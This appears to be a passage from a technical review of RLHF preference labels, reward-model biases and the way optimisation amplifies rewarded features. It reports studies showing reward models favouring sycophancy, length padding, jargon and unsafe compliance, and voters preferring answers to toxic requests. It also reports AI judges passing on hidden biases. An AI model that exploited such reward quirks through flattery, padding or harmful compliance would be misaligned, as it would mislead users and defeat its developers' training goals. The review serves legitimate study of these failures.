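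The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where the features reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789. Much of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings reach only 0.647. Some of the missing information may be how well a response suits its prompt, which an embedding of the response alone can't fully capture. Adding terms for how prompt and response combine raised the score to 0.674. A list of what HH-RLHF annotators liked, if drawn from these features, is therefore far from complete.

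Some Community Alignment annotators explained in writing why they chose a response. A language model classified 60.4% of 5,000 such explanations as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. Matches didn't depend on direction, so praise for a list counted as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. The result supports the claim that the features concern things annotators noticed, but it doesn't confirm the estimates of which features they liked or disliked.

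All of these figures are for open-ended conversation in English. Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may dominate the choice between responses and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

### What annotators favoured

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post and uses upvotes as the label. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset. The table lists some of the effects that Movva and colleagues estimated.

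| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown headings, lists, bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
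| Community Alignment | direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| PRISM | informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply | +44 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

Direct answers and structured formatting did well fairly consistently across datasets, as earlier studies would suggest. The most lopsided result in the table is for paragraphs in Community Alignment, where an answer in prose wins only about 26% of the time against an equally long answer with lists.

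The votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena are more worrying. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that voters overwhelmingly chose answers that complied with toxic requests over answers that correctly refused them. Voters also disfavored responses that avoid sexual descriptions (−14 points), and this effect did not change when the researchers excluded pairs with an explicit refusal.

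These effects are correlations. Different models wrote the two answers in each Chatbot Arena pair, so answers with Markdown could win partly because stronger models use more of it. In October 2025, Movva and colleagues' tables counted the features that "affect preference". They changed "affect" to "predict" in the published version, and in both versions they note that they can't be sure any feature influenced a choice. The distinction hardly matters for training. Even if Markdown wins only because stronger models use it, a weak answer with the same headings and bullets will still be rewarded for them.

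To test whether assertiveness influences people's judgments, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs that deliberately varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also affected the errors that annotators reported, so a confident tone can change how accurate an answer seems. This weakens the case for asking annotators to rate accuracy separately. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factuality and consistency. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness disproportionately. They think that trained, well-motivated annotators could reduce the problem.

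The preference labels in HH-RLHF penalize uncertainty. Annotators may only have wanted an answer where a good one was possible, but a reward model could learn the cruder rule that uncertainty is bad and also penalize an honest "I don't know". Movva and colleagues connect the penalty in the labels to earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

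Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so its features don't line up with those of the others. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues took 10,000 random response pairs from each and had GPT-5-mini judge which response in each pair better fitted each of 12 general descriptions. The preferences in Chatbot Arena and Reddit tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

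Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped strongly in Chatbot Arena but hurt in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of all 12 features. Responses that stressed harms and negative consequences did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment. Preferences about safety also conflict. Refusing lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points in Chatbot Arena, and fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF.

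The datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and writers, so their opposing labels don't prove that the people behind them want different things. A Reddit commenter's joke may simply be funnier than a chatbot's. Whatever the cause, developers often pool such datasets for training.

Suppose jokes win 60% of 30,000 comparisons in one dataset and 40% of 10,000 in another. Jokes then win 55% of the combined comparisons. If nothing in a pair reveals which dataset it came from, a Bradley-Terry fit gives jokes a bonus of about $\ln(55/45) = 0.2$ everywhere, including on the kind of prompt where annotators disliked them. With 10,000 comparisons from each dataset, the bonus disappears, although both groups of annotators had a preference. The bonus therefore depends on the relative sizes of the datasets. The source of a label is hidden context unless the prompts reveal it, as they did for the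 two halves of HH-RLHF.

### Reversing labels on refusals

A developer who finds an unwanted preference can edit the labels behind it. Movva and colleagues swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in up to 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model on the edited data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models. A model trained on the original labels answered 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing, so training on these votes had produced a systematic preference for unsafe answers. With 1,000 labels reversed, the model answered 46.2% correctly. Accuracy on the other questions, including maths and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

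The reward model still fails more than half of the safety questions, so it is far from safe. The experiment also tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on the new scores would behave.

Reversing labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's. Movva and colleagues call the original votes misaligned, and for many of the pairs that seems right. But one pair they list concerns a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten her companions. One model wrote the scene, and the other declined because it implied harm. Reversing that label rewards a refusal to write black comedy, which many readers would consider the worse answer. A developer could read the 1,000 pairs before reversing their labels.

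Chatbot Arena also uses the same votes to rank models publicly by Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess. When Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 labels and recalculated the scores for 30 models, 16 of them moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Written principles instead of features

None of this editing would have been possible without first finding the refusal feature, and another method for explaining labels missed it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles, or "constitution", that lets a language model reproduce the original choices. If $p$ stands for those choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, the aim is to find

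$$\arg\max_{c\,:\,|c| \le n} \ \mathrm{agreement}\big(p,\ p_M(c)\big),$$

where agreement is the percentage of identical choices and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. A language model reads pairs and proposes principles that might explain them. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests the survivors against the labels and discards those that do poorly.

Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from their own method with the ten leading principles from the other on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When they put both lists into one regression per dataset, the counts fell to 34 and 21. The test favored their method, because it was based on regression coefficients and they had picked their ten features by coefficient size. Even so, the principles did better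 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of them were significant in the joint regression, compared with four of the features.

None of the principles captured Chatbot Arena's preference for unsafe answers or for Markdown. They were broader, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". A principle like that applies to many pairs, which is useful for reproducing choices, but a developer looking for an unexpected side effect needs the narrower features.

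### When irrelevance looks like dislike

Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the effect of sustainability in Community Alignment, where responses fare 34 points worse when they emphasise it. Dislike of environmentalism may not explain this effect, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

The pairs suggest another explanation, that annotators preferred answers that stuck to the question. In one pair, a user wants ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the rejected response urges renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. In another, a beginner wants to build a website, and the rejected response gives advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The chosen response stayed on topic in both pairs. The way the responses were generated probably contributed, because a model that must produce four answers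 with diverse values will bring values into questions that don't call for them.

A reward model could fit these labels by penalising digressions or by penalising sustainability, and the pairs do little to distinguish the two. If it penalises sustainability, it will also lower the score of a good answer to a question about cutting emissions from home heating. A developer could separate the two explanations by collecting labels on prompts where sustainability is relevant.

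*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that could help locate such problems. It sorts the data into clusters by topic and measures how strongly the labels favour or disfavour a concept within each cluster. It keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. A penalty for sustainability that appears only in questions about fashion looks like a sensible response to context. If the penalty also appears in questions about energy, the concept is more likely to be a spurious feature.

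Irrelevance may not fully explain the effect, which varied in strength with annotators' politics and country. Some annotators may have tolerated the digression because they shared the sentiment, while others may have been voting against the sentiment itself.

### Disagreement within one dataset

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much annotators differ. They gave each annotator $i$ her own weight for feature $j$ and assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution:

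$$w_{j,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(w_j,\ \tau_j^2).$$

Here $w_j$ is the average weight and $\tau_j$ is the spread between annotators. A large spread means that annotators' tastes differ on feature $j$.

Formatting divided annotators more than anything else. The weight for paragraphs instead of lists averaged −0.37, with a spread of 0.42. The next largest spread was 0.22, shared by several features including sustainability, and the spread for mentions of food was only 0.07. Assuming that the formatting weights follow a normal curve, Movva and colleagues estimate from the average and spread that 18% of annotators have a weight above zero, meaning they prefer paragraphs to lists. The estimate is based on annotators who labelled many conversations.

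With a single reward score, the 18% get the same bulleted answers as everyone else. The researchers gave each annotator a personal weight for this feature, estimated from up to 16 of her conversations. This improved the AUC for predicting her remaining choices by up to 1.1%. They regard formatting as safe to personalise, unlike politics, where giving people what they already prefer could create echo chambers.

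### Whether a group's traits pass through its labels

The weight given to paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender. A developer who recruits mostly young graduates may therefore end up with a different house style from one who recruits older people, even if both use the same prompts and instructions. Political groups differed over sustainability and spiritual reflections. In all these cases the responses differ on the feature, so a reward model can learn a group's taste as it learns any other preference.

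It is less clear whether labels can carry an annotator trait that has nothing to do with the responses. If annotators from one country choose between recipes, a model trained on their choices could learn to favor numbered steps, but it has no obvious way to learn their views on taxation. It could learn those views only if people who hold them also choose recipes differently, and if the model already associates that style of recipe with those views.

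Experiments with AI judges show that something like this can happen under favourable conditions. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of invented words or numbers. They gave a judge model a preference for one animal, had it score the lists, and trained the writing models on those scores. In 17 of 48 test settings, the writing model's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal, although neither the lists nor the scores mentioned it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI judge's bias can pass through binary choices alone, though unevenly.

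Kim and Choi measured small shifts. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. In their main experiments the judge was built on the same base model as the writer, and they detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Human annotators resemble the model being trained even less, so we can infer little about people from these results. But the results do give developers a reason to examine the labels of AI judges as closely as those of humans. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) adapts a procedure similar to that of Movva and colleagues for this purpose. It describes features that a reader could recognise in a response, so it would probably miss a bias hidden in lists of numbers.

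## How reward models turn weak correlations into strong preferences

A reward model learns to use any feature that helps predict which response annotators prefer. A feature such as Markdown can therefore affect the reward even if it never influenced an annotator.

### How length gets credit for quality

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that annotators judge by quality alone and ignore length. For each pair of responses, let $q$ be the difference in quality and $\ell$ the difference in length, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Longer responses tend to be slightly better, so $q$ and $\ell$ have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$. The reward model infers quality imperfectly from the text. Its estimate of $q$ is $\tilde q = q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $s^2$, unrelated to quality or length.

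The best linear prediction of $q$ has the form $w_q \tilde q + w_\ell\, \ell$, and its error must be uncorrelated with both inputs. That condition gives two equations,

$$(1+s^2)\,w_q + \rho\, w_\ell = 1, \qquad \rho\, w_q + w_\ell = \rho,$$

with the solution

$$w_q = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\rho\, s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}.$$

| Noise variance $s^2$ | Weight on observed quality | Weight on length |
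|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

If the reward model could measure quality perfectly, it would give length no weight. When its estimate is noisy, length adds information about quality. If two responses look equally good, the longer one is probably a little better, because longer responses are a little better on average. Once the noise variance exceeds about 3, length gets more weight than observed quality. A Bradley-Terry model fit to the annotators' choices would give length and observed quality weights in the same ratio if all these quantities follow normal distributions.

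These weights assume unlimited data, so collecting more labels of the same kind would not change them. Testing on new pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem either. At a noise variance of 4, observed quality alone explains 20% of the variation in true quality, and adding length raises this to 26%, so a developer who picks the most accurate reward model will pick one that uses length.

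At the same noise level, padding a response by one standard deviation without changing its quality raises its reward by 0.24, while improving its quality by one standard deviation at the same length raises the reward by only 0.19.

Real reward models show a similar contrast between familiar and misleading cases. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it ordered 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Surface features are a poorer guide to quality in the hard pairs.

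### What the labels can identify

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested what happens when two features that usually occur together appear separately. They generated labels from UltraFeedback's ratings using a fixed formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then built training sets that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated, and trained a reward model on each set without giving it the ratings.

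| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy when the correlation turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely changes, so an ordinary test would not reveal the damage. The gap exists even without any correlation, but it doubles by the last row. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two ratings is 0.63.

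Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain such failures using causal inference, the study of when observational data can substitute for an experiment. They treat the prompt and the two responses like a medical treatment, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. The developer wants to know what people would choose if a response were, say, shorter but otherwise the same. Developers can learn this from observed choices if three conditions hold. The recorded choice must be the one the annotator would make for that pair, the assignment of texts to annotators must be unrelated to their preferences, and every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing.

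No dataset contains every possible text, so the last condition has to apply to features instead. Every combination of features must be possible, and the features must capture everything that affects the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. Complete answers are rarely short, so few answers in the data can show which of the two properties people valued. The developer therefore needs a great deal of data to tell them apart, and no amount would be enough if the two never varied independently. In the length example above, all combinations occur, but the reward model's noisy estimate leaves out part of what drove the choices, and the model attributes that part to length.

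The condition about annotators fails easily when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users, get more technical answers and may also prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that jargon suits medical questions, even though a layperson asking the same question would want plain language.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this kind of confounding using HH-RLHF, with extra labels from GPT-3.5 for whichever criterion, helpfulness or harmlessness, the original label didn't cover. They gave each reward model the criterion for each label and varied how often that criterion matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, none of the three model designs reached 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to prompts meant to elicit harm. Accuracy rose as the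 training data included more mismatches.

These conditions are sufficient for learning what people would choose, but not strictly necessary, because data from several sources can sometimes make up for a missing condition. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers deliberately vary features when they collect labels, instead of relying on whatever pairs users produce.

### Changing one feature at a time

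The same approach can show what an existing reward model has learned. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses meant to differ in only one feature. They studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

GPT-4o wrote an answer, then rewrote it to add the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any quirks that GPT-4o introduces by rewriting should appear on both sides of the comparison.

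Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, which call for precise answers. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

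The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The *miscalibration rate* is the share in which the reward model and the human majority choose different versions. If $m_i$ is 1 when the reward model favours the version with more of the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ records the same for the human majority, then

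$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. On average, the models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 20.9%. The models favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them.

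The results for structure and sycophancy show why both skew and disagreement with people need to be measured. Reward models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people favoured it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. A strong preference for lists therefore isn't necessarily an error on these questions. For sycophancy, reward models had a slightly lower skew than people but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, so the two often favoured agreement on different pairs.

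The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs directly. These AI judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges could add a preference for sycophancy that the humans didn't have.

### From the training labels to the scores

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one of the two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

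A Bradley-Terry model with no other information would turn these shares into modest score leads of $\ln(65.5/34.5) = 0.64$ for structure and $\ln(54.4/45.6) = 0.18$ for jargon. If two responses differ only in jargon, even a lead of 0.18 means the one with more jargon always scores higher. A reward model could therefore fit the labels perfectly and still have a skew rate of 100% on such pairs. Some of the apparent exaggeration thus comes from treating a probability of preference as a definite choice. The exaggeration still matters in practice because best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores.

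The researchers also measured how the difference in each feature within the rewritten pairs correlated with the choices of people and reward models. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the reward models' choices than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. Their signs are opposite, so on average people leaned slightly against the features that raised the reward.

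Imbalanced labels are a plausible source of the preference for structure and jargon, but they explain the preference for length less well. The correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample as on the rewritten pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. The training labels therefore give no obvious reason for reward models to favour the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train the models on data that differed only in having the imbalances removed, so their analysis of the labels is only suggestive.

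With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The gap between people and reward models on length is much larger than that, but small differences, such as the one for sycophancy, could be chance. The human verdicts are also noisy, since the reported agreement rates imply that all three judges chose the same version in only about one in six of the length pairs. Even an excellent reward model would disagree with many two-to-one majorities. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs because the questions required expertise, so the judges knew the purpose of the study.

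Machine rewriting doesn't isolate features perfectly either. In one of the paper's examples, lengthening a plain sentence about exercise also adds information and jargon, with mentions of jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. In its example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, so a reward model that favours the vague answer may be responding to its structure. The appendix also prints the wrong instruction for removing structure, asking GPT-4o to remove agreeable language instead. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiment used it, the structure pairs didn't isolate structure.

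### Hedging, position and length in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these difficulties by using questions with known answers. It tested an older reward model based on the small language model DeBERTa and four newer ones, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

A test of hedging changes almost nothing but the hedge. One response begins "The answer is", and the other begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had the hedge and the wrong one didn't, reward models chose correctly 22.6 percentage points less often on average. A hedge makes a correct answer a little less useful, so a small penalty is reasonable, but it should not be large enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. A hedge improves a wrong answer, yet the top-ranked model scored the hedged version higher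 on only 0.7% of grade-school maths questions.

The researchers also found that scores depend on where the correct option appears in a list within the question. A reward model scores one response at a time, so this is separate from the order in which an annotator sees two responses. When the question listed four possible answers in a sentence, the top-ranked model's accuracy on maths differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct one came first or last. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the difference was 1.8 points. The newer models generally did better when the correct option came first, while the DeBERTa model did better when it came last. Annotators' tastes seem unlikely to have produced this effect, since developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. It may come from the underlying language model or from chance patterns in the data.

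To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct maths solutions from an average of about 171 words to 477. The DeBERTa model scored the correct solution above a wrong one in 49.5% of cases when the correct one was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. For one from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

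Yet on the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, the newer models still gave higher scores to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Both findings can be true because longer responses in an ordinary collection may contain more useful content, while the expanded maths solutions mostly contain more words. The correlation between length and reward across natural responses can therefore have the opposite sign from the effect of adding length to a response. When it does, a developer who looked only at the correlation would correct the reward in the wrong direction.

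### Familiar writers

A reward model can also favour responses that resemble the writing of a particular language model. To measure this, Fein and colleagues computed $s_m(y \mid x)$, the log-probability that language model $m$ assigns to response $y$, divided by the response's length in bytes. A fluent, predictable response scores highly under every language model, so they subtracted the median for the other models:

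$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

A positive value means that the response is more typical of $m$ than of the others. They calculated this for ten language models on 4,800 responses and correlated it with the rewards. In absolute value, the correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Squaring these figures suggests that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and with 4–16% in the stronger cases.

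Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as contamination by style, but they could also reflect quality. If one language model writes better answers, responses typical of it will deserve higher rewards. The researchers repeated the analysis with other measures of typicality and other sets of language models, but none of these checks held quality fixed. So the correlations don't show how much reward a response would gain if only its style changed.

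Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide more direct evidence that the writer matters to what a reward model learns. They trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, where responses come from 21 language models. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets, so they could compare how well the reward models predicted a choice when they had trained on it and when they hadn't:

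$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{correct}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

They then tested which properties of a response pair predicted the reward models' performance, using 84 features of each response along with information about users and conversations. The strongest predictor was which language models had written the responses, although the reward models never received those models' names and could infer them only from the text.

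The reward models tended to give higher scores to language models that people also liked, so their preferences partly reflect real differences in quality. Their errors came when an annotator chose the response from a generally less popular model. Accuracy on those pairs fell substantially if the reward models hadn't trained on them, but only moderately if they had. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models link a language model's style to its popularity and memorise the exceptions. Similarly, a teacher who recognises her pupils' handwriting might grade an essay by its author's past marks. She would usually be right, but she would undervalue a weak pupil's best work.

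In the Community Alignment dataset, the same language model wrote all the answers in each set, so knowing which model wrote an answer could not help predict the annotator's choice. Reward models still did much worse on held-out choices from annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators were recruited in a second round aimed at people with less schooling. Verhoeven and colleagues found that this group's English and topics did not differ from those of the other annotators, and infer that the reward models had memorised something about the group through its prompts and choices. The experiments used a base model with 1 billion parameters, but a smaller run with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

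### Scoring a whole vocabulary

All these tests start from a feature that somebody thought to examine. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A *token* is a word, part of a word or symbol that a language model treats as a unit, and the models' vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

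Reward models with similar purposes produced very different rankings. Two from the same developer put "LOVE" and "freedom" at the top, but the bottom of one list was mostly words for violence and abuse, while the bottom of the other was mostly fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those of more than 12,000 volunteers, who had ranked over 7,000 things, people and concepts on a website through pairwise choices. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, average agreement was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and volunteers. A developer who swaps one highly rated reward model for another may therefore change the preferences the policy learns.

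The reward models also tended to score common words higher. For a question about the greatest thing, this might be because positive words are more common in English. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is, the effect remained significant in five of the ten reward models. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight. A reward model starts out as a language model trained to predict text, so it may keep some of its tendency to favour likely words. A feature would then affect the reward even without support from the preference labels. The researchers also found fairly weak evidence that reward models built on the same base model rank words more similarly.

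The most troubling results concern groups of people. Volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th, but the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. One reward model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores as an answer to a question that asked for something great. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms often appear in the rejected answers of safety datasets, because those datasets contain many hateful prompts and responses. If so, the cause is similar to that in the length example. Annotators would have rejected answers for being hateful, and a reward model that couldn't reliably tell hateful mentions from neutral ones would have lowered its loss by penalising the words themselves.

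The researchers did not trace these scores back to training examples. The volunteers don't represent the general population, and they saw pictures beside the items. Reward models don't usually score one-word answers, so a low rank here doesn't prove that a full answer about Black history would lose reward. Testing that would require pairs of complete answers that differ only in the group they mention.

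## How optimisation amplifies whatever the reward favours

A reward model that scores jargon slightly too high does no harm until a developer optimises a policy against it. How much jargon the policy then produces depends on how much extra reward jargon earns, how strongly the developer optimises, and how often the base policy already used jargon. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the change that optimisation causes. The paper uses the formula to trace agreement with users' false beliefs back to annotators' choices, but it applies to any feature of a response.

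### The change in a feature is a covariance

Let $g(x,y)$ measure a feature, such as the number of words in a response, or 1 if the response contains a list and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each response by the weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, which is the average weight under the base policy. For a given prompt, the average of $g$ under the optimal policy is therefore

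$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Subtracting the base policy's own average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

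Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of the $\beta$ used here, so a larger value of their $\beta$ means more optimisation pressure. The feature increases if responses with more of it tend to have larger weights, and decreases if they tend to have smaller ones.

The covariance doesn't show why those responses have larger weights. Suppose worked examples raise the reward and headings don't affect it, but base responses with worked examples usually have headings too. Training will then make headings more common as well. An increase in a feature during training therefore doesn't prove that the reward model favours it directly.

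For a feature that is either present or absent, let $p$ be its share of base responses, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of responses with and without it. The change in its share is then

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

Suppose 30% of base responses contain a list, and a list adds 1 point to the reward, all else equal. Then $m_1/m_0 = e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, optimisation multiplies the odds of a list by 2.7, which raises the share of responses with a list to 54%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the share reaches 76%. The table adds a feature that earns the same bonus but appears in only one base response in 1,000.

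| Optimisation | Share if the feature starts at 30% | Share if it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 54% | 0.3% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 76% | 0.7% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.99% | 96% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | 0.4% |
| Best-of-100 | almost 100% | 10% |

If the base policy never shows a feature, or always does, $p(1-p)$ is zero and no amount of pressure changes its share. But a rare feature can become dominant, as the row for $\beta = 0.1$ shows. A developer who reads 300 base responses will probably not see a feature that occurs once in 1,000, and may wrongly conclude that training can't amplify it.

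### Selecting the best of several samples

Best-of-N has its own version of the formula. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a new response from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. A sampled response wins if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ samples can be the winner. Best-of-N thus multiplies the base probability of each response by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$. These weights average 1, so

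$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

The proof assumes that two samples never tie for the highest reward. Ties are common in the list example, but we can calculate the probability of getting a list directly. Any response with a list outranks any response without one, so best-of-4 returns a list unless all four samples lack one. The probability of getting a list is therefore $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$.

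Suppose other qualities also affect the reward, adding normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 1 point, equally for responses with and without lists. The optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ still produces lists 54% of the time, because the variation raises $m_1$ and $m_0$ by the same factor. Best-of-4 now gives only 52%, since a good response without a list can beat a mediocre one with a list. Best-of-N also can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely as before, because the weight $N\,U^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$.

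### When a few extreme scores decide the direction

If $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the rewards, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change in a feature is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

where the right-hand side is for a feature that is present or absent, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the mean rewards with and without it. Under weak pressure, a developer can therefore predict the direction by comparing two means. In the list example with $\beta = 10$, the approximation predicts a rise of 2.1 percentage points, in agreement with the exact formula. With $\beta = 0.1$ it predicts an impossible rise of 210 points.

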